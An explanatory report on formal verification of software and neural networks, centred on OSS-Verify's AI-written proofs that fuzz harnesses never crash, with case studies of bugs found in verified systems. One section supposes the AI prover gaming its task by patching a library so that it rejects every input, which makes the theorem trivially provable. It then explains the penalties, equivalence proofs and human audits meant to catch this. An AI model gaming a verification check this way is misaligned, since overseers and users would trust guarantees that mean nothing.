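For a file this large, the parser reserves about 5 MB and runs past the end of it after some 50,000 records. Every file with fewer than 42.9 million records works. Fuzzers seldom try files of this size, because long inputs are slow to run and short ones are enough to trigger most bugs. A prover has to show that the reserved memory is large enough for any number of records up to the limit, and that step fails.

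The 64 MB limit still matters. If the parser reserved 50 bytes for each record, the overflow would need about 86 million records, too many for a 64 MB file, so the theorem would be true even though the bug remained. Anthropic and Theorem can raise the limit, but they have to regenerate the statement and repeat the proof.

### Patches that make the theorem easy

Claude can change the library as well as write the proof, so it could cheat. If a patch made `open` fail on every input, the harness above would never read anything, so it could not crash. The pipeline would generate a theorem about the patched program, and Rocq would correctly accept a short proof of it. That proof would be similar to the vacuous ones described earlier, although the theorem would be worded the same as for any other library.

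OSS-Verify has three safeguards against this. Claude loses credit for each patch, gains some back by proving which inputs the patch affects, and every patch goes into a log for auditing. The second safeguard is the most informative. If D is the set of affected inputs, Claude has to prove that

new(x) = old(x) for every x outside D,

where old and new are the program's behaviour before and after the patch. A good repair to the made-up parser could reject any file with more than 42 million records. D then contains only such files, and the proof shows that the parser treats all others exactly as before. For the patch that makes `open` always fail, D would contain every input that the library used to accept, and an auditor could see at once that something was wrong.

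The penalties and credits only discourage bad patches, so the guarantee still depends on the audit. Auditing the patches is much more practical than reading the proofs, since even hundreds of patches are short compared with 180 million lines of Rocq. The developers who maintain the libraries are also familiar with this kind of work.

Where Claude had to change a library, the theorem applies only to the changed version. People who still run the old version have no guarantee, and their version contains a publicly described bug.

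### What the proofs cost

OSS-Verify covers 239 harnesses, which its developers call entry points. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the proofs' total length at 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 proof has about 180 lines per instruction, but it establishes much more than the absence of crashes.

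People used to write such proofs by hand. seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites a retrospective by the seL4 team, who wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. Their first proof had about 200,000 lines, so they produced roughly 10,000 lines per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's work, because people try to keep proofs short and an AI system has little reason to. But even if nine in ten lines were unnecessary, the rest would take 1,800 person-years to write by hand.

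Langley explains that a proof's length matters little because, once the statement is right, any proof of it will do, however clumsy. He makes two exceptions, for complicated proofs, which can use up the checker's memory, and for badly organised ones, which are hard to repair when the code changes. Repairs are a bigger problem for OSS-Verify than for a proof about source code, because a new version of the compiler can change the machine instructions even if nobody has touched the library. Langley suggests that with enough automation people may be able to worry less about repairs, since an AI system can do them.

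The remaining cost is mostly computing. Companies charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text, and Lim and colleagues name token cost as one of the main things to reduce. They also suggest reusing proofs about code that several libraries share. This is worthwhile because static linking gives each program its own copy of the common functions it uses.

### A second read

Lim and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, have worked on fuzzing for more than a decade. They accept that the proofs are correct, but argue that fuzz harnesses make poor specifications. In their example, the harness shown above calls a `read` function that works roughly like this:

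```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos >= h.size:
        return 0                    // nothing left to read
    if len > h.size:
        len = h.size                // wrong: should be h.size - h.pos
    copy len bytes, starting at h.data + h.pos, into buffer
    h.pos = h.pos + len
    return len
```

The handle stores the size of the data and the current position, pos. The function should copy at most the size − pos bytes that are left, but it checks the request against the full size.

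The harness reads only once, right after opening, when pos is 0. The number of bytes left then equals the full size, so the comparison is correct for every input. OSS-Verify can prove that this program never crashes on any input up to 64 MB.

Now suppose a program opens 64 bytes of data and reads them in portions of 40. After the first read, pos is 40 and 24 bytes are left. The function accepts the second request because 40 is smaller than 64, and it copies positions 40 to 79. The data ends at position 63, so the caller also receives 16 bytes of whatever lies next in memory, which could be part of a password.

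Programs normally use functions of this kind to read in portions, so the caller has done nothing wrong. The theorem covers every possible input to the harness, but those inputs are only the data. The harness fixes the sequence of calls, the length of the request and the number of open handles, so a function "verified for all inputs" may still be unsafe to use when any of these change.

Lim and colleagues measured what share of each library's public functions the existing harnesses call. They started with 32 projects that had published proofs and excluded OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which each offer more than 2,000 functions, and a third project that was not a library. In the remaining 29, the harness called an average of 22.1% of the public functions. The figure was 58.0% for the compression library zlib, 30.3% for zstd and 6.5% for cJSON.

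These percentages understate how much code the proofs cover, since a function that the harness calls may call many others. They can also overstate how thorough the proofs are. The harness for the library cgif calls every public function, but it may call them in only one order.

How serious the gap is depends on the attacker. Someone who sends a malicious file controls its bytes but usually not which functions the receiving program calls. If that program uses the library as the harness does, the theorem covers what the attacker can do, within the limits of the model. If the program reads the file in portions and the harness does not, the theorem offers no protection. A developer can check for this by comparing the program with the harness, but has to know that the harness is part of the claim. The headline of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*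 (2026) makes this clear, whereas Smith's headline refers only to Claude verifying the libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains more generally that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

### Every legal sequence of calls

One fix is to let the input choose the calls as well as the data, provided the harness generates all the legal sequences of calls and no others. A harness that called functions in any order would soon try to read from a handle it had never opened. The resulting crash would be the caller's fault, but it would make the theorem false even for a bug-free library.

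Lim and colleagues call such a program a *verification harness*. For the example library, it works roughly as follows:

```
verification_test(input):
    h = none
    while input has at least two bytes left:
        take the next two bytes as kind and arg
        OPEN:   if h is open, close it first
                h = open(the next arg bytes of input)
        READ:   if h is open, read(h, buffer, arg mod 64)
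        CLOSE:  if h is open, close(h) and set h = none
    if h is open, close it
```

One input makes the harness open 64 bytes and then read 40 bytes twice. This run crashes, so the theorem can't be proved until `read` is fixed.

The checks on h keep the sequence legal. They implement ordering rules that an AI agent states in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for claims about sequences. The rule that a program may read only while a handle is open becomes:

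(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", and "p W q" means that p stays true until q happens, or forever if q never does. So no read may happen before the first open, or after a close until the next open. Because this is a safety property, the harness can enforce it by skipping forbidden calls.

AI agents largely automate building these harnesses. One agent reads the library's code and documentation to find the rules, a second writes the harness, a third writes the formulas, and a last stage checks that the harness and formulas agree. For the 29 libraries, the agents found 234 ordering rules, and the new harnesses call an average of 89.3% of the public functions. The researchers then reviewed each harness by hand.

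One advantage of fuzz harnesses is that developers wrote them before anyone thought of proving them. With a verification harness, an AI system also decides what counts as legal use, and it can copy a bug from the code into the rules, as with the AI-written specifications discussed earlier. An agent that studied the `read` function above might conclude that callers may read only once per handle, and the harness would then never read twice. The comparison with the documentation is meant to catch such mistakes.

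Even the example harness does not quite cover every well-behaved caller. Since arg is one byte, the harness can open at most 255 bytes of data and would miss a bug that needs tens of megabytes. The fuzz harness passes on the whole input. The example harness also keeps only one handle open at a time, a limitation the researchers criticise in the fuzz harness. Developers could fix both problems, but for now it is better to use the two harnesses together than to choose between them.

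Verification harnesses are also much harder to prove. The fuzz harness makes one fixed sequence of calls from a fresh start, so a prover can follow the program from call to call. The verification harness has a loop that can run for any number of rounds, and the library remembers what happened in earlier ones. The proof therefore needs an invariant that describes every state a legal caller can bring about. For the example, its main part is

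pos ≤ size.

The invariant that pos is at most size holds after opening, when pos is 0. A correct `read` adds at most size − pos to pos, so the invariant still holds afterward. The faulty version takes pos from 40 to 80 when size is 64, so the proof fails at the line with the bug.

The invariant must also connect the harness to the library, for instance by stating that whenever the harness treats h as open, h points to memory that the library has allocated and not yet freed. In a real library, the state may be many linked objects, some belonging to the caller and some to the library. The prover has to find an invariant that covers all of them and prove it for the compiled machine code, which no longer contains the names and types a programmer would use to express it. Lim and colleagues think that provers may have to recover some of that information from the source code.

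The researchers have published the 29 harnesses as challenges for others to prove. The harnesses are already useful for ordinary fuzzing, and the researchers found new bugs when they tried this. Those bugs are better evidence for their argument than the example, which they constructed to make the point, but they don't say how many they found.

### Specifications from other places

Harnesses are easier to generate for Rust, because its types already contain part of the contract. A safe Rust function has to be memory-safe for every argument of the right type, so a tool can call it with arbitrary values without working out which calls are legal. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a tool called Autoharness that does this for each suitable function in a library. Volunteers had been writing contracts for the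 standard library by hand, but progress stalled around October 2025 with only a small fraction done. C's types contain much less of this information, so the rules for a C library have to come from its documentation.

A harness that only detects crashes cannot check some properties. In the same project, according to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that format. The requirement came from the standard, which is written in English, so a person or a program had to translate it into a formal specification.

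In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went further and had an AI agent write specifications in Lean with human guidance. They verified the reference software for the messaging protocol Signal. They proved properties including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. A program can lack this property and never crash. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. People have to check those 26,000 lines, whereas a fuzz harness often fits on a page.

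### The same idea on x86

OSS-Verify's theorems are about RISC-V programs that use musl, a small version of the C standard library. Most people run the same libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger version, so their machine code is different. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean model for x86 and a proof about complete runs of a program linked with glibc. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 had started the project only in mid-September.

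The function that compares two pieces of text illustrates the extra work. Its musl version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions. On the processor that Zellic used, glibc chooses a version that compares many bytes at once and has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps. The proof must cover this function even if the programmer never calls it, because glibc uses it during startup. Before a simple C program reaches its first line, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many different instructions as musl on RISC-V.

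| | OSS-Verify | Zellic and V12 | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | x86 | 64-bit ARM |
| What the proofs cover | 239 harnesses for 123 libraries | Complete runs of a program with glibc | Signal's reference software |
| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | Written for the program | Written by an AI agent with human guidance |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean | Lean |

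Under the x86 theorem, every run that reaches the program's first line ends in a specified way. Before that point, glibc may crash or get stuck, though the theorem limits what the program may do, such as what it may print. The theorem would therefore hold even if every run crashed immediately. OSS-Verify's theorems would not, because they require the program to end normally.

Its assumptions are narrower too. The processor has to match the one in Zellic's test machine, because a program may use different glibc functions on another x86 processor, and the proof would not cover those. Linux must grant every request for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The model also excludes multithreaded programs and programs that load glibc when they start, as most Linux programs do.

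## What testers found in verified systems

A verified system can still fail because of an error in its specification, model, assumptions or proof checker, and the cases so far do not show which of these is most often at fault. Better evidence comes from testers who searched verified systems for all kinds of faults, including those the theorems did not cover.

### Random programs for a verified compiler

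CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested it and ten other compilers. The researchers' tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each print a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of the program's variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote usually shows which.

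The comparison works only for programs with a single correct result. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and 52 others up to the compiler. Csmith therefore has to generate complicated programs whose results depend on none of these.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors got this function wrong:

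```
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

Since `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, the function should return 1, but the compiled version returned 0. This bug and five others were in CompCert's front end, which handles the source text and which the proof did not yet cover. Two more came from the model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected such numbers, and CompCert's developers had left the limit out of the model because they expected it to do so.

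Csmith mainly targets the middle of a compiler, where optimizations happen. It found bugs there in every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to the number conversions that had caused trouble in the front end. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations.

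Finding and fixing bugs also greatly improved the ordinary compilers. In an experiment with a million random programs, the share that LLVM mistranslated fell from 7.5% in its worst version to 0.0002% in a later one. But those bugs had to be found before developers could fix them, whereas Csmith found none in CompCert's optimizations. Csmith's programs contain no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the six years of testing give no evidence about how CompCert handles those.

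### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In each prototype, several servers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by using a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted disk writes.

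Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, erased its old data snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi also separated commands with line breaks but didn't check for line breaks inside a client's text, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. Another crash happened in code generated from the verified part. If a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function that listed them for it ran out of stack memory, a possibility the proof did not cover.

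Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers carried out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not count it as a bug. In Chapar, an example client was supposed to check that a photo existed, but its assertion could never fail because it repeated a condition that the program had just tested.

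The other three bugs were in the verification tools, though not in the part that does the reasoning. IronFleet's build program read Dafny's summary, which reported no errors, and stopped before the line reporting that the solver had crashed. It therefore accepted any program, even one that asserted a false statement. The solver crashed because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. Interrupting Dafny on Linux or macOS also produced a message that the files were verified.

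Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the verified systems' protocols, the rules that keep the servers consistent, and found none in a study that took more than eight months. Four unverified systems had 12 protocol bugs reported in one year, with at least one in each. The researchers warn against comparing bug counts directly because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, verification seems to have prevented mistakes in the protocols, which are the hardest part to get right.

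### A compression program with a round-trip proof

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is:

For every byte array x of fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes and every compression level, decompress(compress(x, level)) = x.

The limit is 1024³ bytes, or one gibibyte. In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan gave the program to a Claude agent to attack, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

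One was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, using the first 24 for its own records. It calculated the sum in 64 bits, so for n = 2^64 − 1 it got

24 + (2^64 − 1) − 2^64 = 23.

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

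The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered. The parser read a size from the ZIP header and requested that much memory without comparing it with the length of the file. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. The standard `unzip` program handles such files without crashing.

The lack of memory errors is probably due more to Lean itself than to the round-trip theorem. The theorem covers data that lean-zip compressed itself, but the fuzzers also fed it corrupt archives. Lean, like safe Rust, is meant to prevent stray reads and writes in every program, verified or not. The unverified parser also had no such errors in its own code.

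### Newer tests

*Keel* (2026) provides a closer comparison because it tests a verified program and an unverified one that do the same job. Linux can run small programs inside its kernel, and in the design that Keel supports, each program comes with a certificate that the kernel checks. *Keel* proves its certificate checker correct, then tests it and an existing unverified checker on about 64 million altered certificates. The verified checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the same test found five bugs in the unverified one. Some of the known bugs in the unverified checker could make the Linux kernel fail on a certificate as short as 180 bytes. Keel's developers ran the test themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

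The results for cryptographic libraries are less favourable. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, including a byte-order mistake that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof.

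In February, Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen had written in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, replied with a post titled *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). The dispute is partly about what counts as a bug. Users do not run specifications and proofs, so a mistake in one need not be a bug in the program, but it can allow a faulty program to pass verification. By April, the firm's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted 16 vulnerabilities in six of the company's projects.

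Bhargavan also gives the history of HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers verified 245,000 lines of source code, from which they generate C. In nine years they found errors in the specifications twice. More often, users found errors in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code.

### Which premises failed

| Premise that failed | CompCert | Three distributed systems | lean-zip | libcrux and hpke-rs |
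|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4, including a false proof |
| The model fits the processor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code, libraries and runtime work as assumed | 6 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| The verification tools work | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Of these 39 faults, 28 were in unverified code or in the libraries and runtime beneath it. The table leaves out a handful of CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues mention without saying where the faults were. The faults in SP1 and WPA2 described earlier were also in what the proofs assumed.

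A verified system can fail only where one of its premises is false, so every fault fits a row of the table. The studies also add a comparison with similar software. Testers found many optimization bugs in other compilers and protocol bugs in other distributed systems, but they found neither kind in the verified ones.

The proportions are much less certain. All the faults come from a few projects, several of which were research prototypes or early releases. Fuzzers detect crashes more easily than missing requirements, so the table probably understates the share of faults that are in specifications. Neither of the specification bugs in the distributed systems made a server misbehave, and the researchers had to examine the specifications to find them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) also points out that the number of bugs a search finds depends as much on how reliable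 the system already is, including whether it has been fuzzed before, as on the skill of the search.

The pattern still helps in deciding what to test. The faulty parts of the distributed systems were usually only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the specifications, the tools and the shim layer, but not the verified code, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

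### Proof instead of tests at Intel

Regehr's four conditions for replacing tests with a proof seem hard to meet, but Intel came close with part of its Core i7 processor. That part, the *execution cluster*, carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction, the small steps that a processor breaks a program's instructions into. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe how Intel made proof the main check on this cluster.

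The usual method is coverage-driven testing. Engineers list all the interesting situations they can think of and run random inputs until they have reached nearly all of them, hoping to reach most of the unlisted ones too. But an instruction that takes two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, and the simulated chip ran at two or three cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the real one. All the simulation before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of real use.

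Intel ran ordinary tests early in the project but dropped coverage-driven testing of this cluster entirely. Its engineers simulated the circuit with variables in place of specific bits, so a single run covered many inputs, and supplied invariants where simulation alone was not enough. The work took about 20 person-years, and the team was perhaps slightly larger than a normal testing team.

The proofs missed five bugs. Tests of the whole chip caught two of them. The other three reached the first manufactured chips, the lowest number for any cluster, and Intel fixed them before the product was ready. Three of the five misses came from wrong or incomplete specifications, and two from proofs that weren't finished in time. In one case, the circuit and its specification had both inherited material from an earlier processor, and both lacked the same intended change, so the proof succeeded despite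 the bug.

Kaivola and colleagues conclude that proof can replace simulation only if it covers the same parts of the design, checks everything the simulation would have checked, fits in with the remaining tests, and gives timely results. They automatically turned the assumptions behind their proofs into checks that ran during tests of the whole chip, which exposed many wrong assumptions. They also found that proving a few features saves hardly any testing, because engineers still have to exercise those features to reach the situations they forgot to list.

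*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) reports that comprehensive verification of execution engines has become standard in nearly all Intel Core projects. Software that changes often is harder to verify on time. Donaldson cites the seL4 team, who needed about a person-year to redo their proofs after adding one feature, and Amazon engineers whose deployments were late because small edits broke proofs.

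### What aviation authorities accept

Software for commercial aircraft has to follow the standard DO-178. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that under the 1992 version, which relied on testing, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. But a project could spend seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. The next version, DO-178C, came out in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets companies replace some tests with proofs.

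Testers in aviation must show that their tests have executed every part of the program, to a standard that depends on how critical it is. This can reveal missing tests, missing requirements and code that serves no requirement. A proof executes nothing, so DO-333 requires four other activities:

- *Cover.* Engineers prove every requirement in question, and they know, understand and justify every assumption.
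- *Complete.* The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- *Dataflow.* No output depends on an input that the design did not intend it to depend on.
- *Extraneous.* People review the program for code that serves no requirement, including code that can never run.

A company that proves a property of source code must also show that the property holds for the compiled program, and it may use only sound tools. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that the objectives for the compiled program stay the same when engineers verify it formally, but they must review the verification results differently.

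Airbus has replaced some unit tests, which check one function at a time, with proofs for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. An engineer writes each function's requirements as preconditions and postconditions, and a tool checks the C code against them. Airbus still tests the assembled software, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. Although the proofs require extra analysis of the compiler's output, they take less effort overall than unit tests, mainly because they are easier to repeat after a change.

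DO-333 addresses several of the failures described above. If the SP1 team had had to justify every assumption, they would have had to explain why all jump targets should be divisible by 4. But Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement, so the *complete* activity still ends with a manual review.

### Why a proof has no failure rate

Aviation authorities and others want some systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, who estimated how long it would take to test for that rate, also examined two possible shortcuts.

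One is to extrapolate from the bugs already fixed. In an experiment they cite, the chance that a program failed on an input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bug fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear in testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would take as long as testing a single version to the same standard. Butler and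 Finelli therefore conclude that, for such systems, any choice between using several versions and using formal verification has to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental arguments.

A proof cannot supply the missing number. A program either satisfies its specification or does not, and a failure rate arises only because random inputs sometimes reach a fault. A verified program can violate its specification only if a premise of the proof is false, so

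P(violation during a mission) = q × r,

where q is the probability that at least one premise is false, and r is the probability of a violation during the mission if so, on which the proof puts no limit. An engineer who puts q at 1% and knows nothing about r can conclude only that the probability is at most 1%, which is ten million times too high for a target of 10^-9. The value of q is also a judgement about people's work, and the studies above give little reason to make it very small, since at least one premise failed in every project in the table.

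Engineers can combine this judgement with test results if they build two different systems for the same task. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, develop an argument of this kind that does not require anyone to evaluate the dependence between the two. Suppose either of two programs can shut down a reactor. Some 30,000 clean tests show, by the 3/n rule, that one of them fails at most once in 10,000 demands. The other is simple and has a proof, and engineers put the chance that some premise is false at 1%. A shutdown can fail only if the tested program fails and the proof has a false premise, so the probability is at most

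10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6.

Showing the same figure by testing alone would take about three million tests without a failure. The multiplication is valid only if the tested program is no more likely to fail when a premise of the proof is false. If both teams misunderstood when the reactor should shut down, both programs could fail on the same demand.

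## Neural networks and the proposal to prove AI systems safe

A trained neural network is a program with a regular structure. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A verifier can analyse these steps much as it would any other arithmetic. Deciding what to prove is harder, because tasks such as recognising stop signs have no formal definition of a right answer. Researchers therefore mostly prove weaker properties.

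### Local robustness

The most common of these is *local robustness*, which means that no small change to a given example changes the network's label for it. With x for the example and ε for the largest permitted change, the claim is:

For every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x).

The bars stand for distance. Under the usual measure for images, x′ is within ε of x if no pixel value differs by more than ε. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. If each value may stay the same or move up or down by one level, up to 3^3072 images are possible, a number with 1,466 digits. Verifiers usually treat the values as real numbers, so the claim covers infinitely many images.

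Each proof covers only images close to one example. Proofs for 10,000 test photographs therefore cover 10,000 tiny regions, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them. With a fast enough method, a system could check each new photograph as it arrives, but the check would show only that small changes to the photograph don't change its label, not that the label is correct.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network labelled 83.54% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. For 66.04%, a verifier also proved that the network would keep the correct label under any change of up to two levels per pixel value. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to eight levels, the corresponding figures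 were 57.19% and 35.49%. Users can expect similar percentages on new photographs from the same source, but that expectation is a statistical inference from the test set.

### A network with two neurons

Most verified networks use the function relu(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

s = x₁ + x₂

y = relu(s) − relu(s − 1)

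The claim to prove is that y is never negative. The interval method described earlier puts s in [−2, 2], so relu(s) is in [0, 2]. It puts s − 1 in [−3, 1], so relu(s − 1) is in [0, 1]. Their difference, y, is therefore between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. In fact y cannot be −1, because that would require both relu(s) = 0, which needs s to be at most 0, and relu(s − 1) = 1, which needs s to be 2.

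Splitting the problem into cases solves it, because within each case both functions are simple formulas:

| Case | relu(s) | relu(s − 1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| s below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s from 0 to 1 | s | 0 | s |
| s above 1 | s | s − 1 | 1 |

In every case y lies between 0 and 1, so the claim holds for all pairs of inputs.

Practical tools need fewer cases because they replace intervals with straight lines. When s runs from −2 to 2, the graph of relu(s − 1) never rises above the line (s + 2)/4, which joins its two end points. The graph of relu(s) never falls below the line αs, for any α from 0 to 1. Together these give

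y ≥ αs − (s + 2)/4.

With α = 1/4, s cancels out and y is at least −1/2. This bound is better than −1 but still too low, so the tool splits the problem once, at s = 0. Below 0, y is 0. From 0 to 2, relu(s) is exactly s, and the line above relu(s − 1) is now s/2. So y is at least s − s/2, which is never negative in this range.

Carrying such lines from layer to layer is called *bound propagation*, and splitting whenever the bounds are too weak is called *branch and bound*. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools combine the two and run many cases at once on graphics processors. The α in the name of the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, refers to the slope α, which the tool adjusts automatically to get the tightest bound.

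The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Each neuron whose input may be either positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could require 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds determine the sign of most neurons' inputs without splitting into cases, but they can't always do so, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let the inputs a, b and c be 0 for false and 1 for true. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only for a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, and relu(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 in all others. With one such neuron for each condition, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones makes the neurons' outputs add up to 0. Extra neurons can exclude fractions, since x − relu(2x − 1) is positive for every x strictly between 0 and 1.

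A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every puzzle of this kind, but no known method is. Particular cases can still be easy. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The best-known early target was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers had trained 45 networks for it, each with 300 neurons, to choose one of five pieces of advice based on five numbers describing the two aircraft. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property covers a whole region of flight situations rather than just the neighbourhood of one example. Researchers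 could state it because the inputs are physical quantities, such as distance and speed, rather than pixels.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The standard set now has 186 claims, and in 2026 three tools settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per claim. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

The annual competition ranked thirteen tools in 2026, up from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won both times. In the main part of the 2026 competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A deliberately simple tool that propagates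 bounds but never splits cases settled 1,551.

The winner's results varied greatly from one set of networks to another:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Settled | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Two CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 |

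Parameters are the weights and other numbers that a network learns during training. The largest network in the table was easier to verify than the smallest transformers, partly because some of the claims about it allow only a single pixel to change. Difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons could be either active or inactive across the permitted inputs, and on how well straight lines fit the functions in the network.

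The overall figure of 94% is weak evidence of how many networks people could verify in practice, because competitors vote on which benchmarks count in the main part of the competition and some benchmark authors remove the easiest claims in advance. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues also note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16.

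Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but α,β-CROWN still gave one wrong answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955 because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. Organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can expose a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. The verifiers have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, but the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

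### Proofs that fail after rounding

Most of these proofs are about networks that calculate with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order of the calculation can affect the result. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs.

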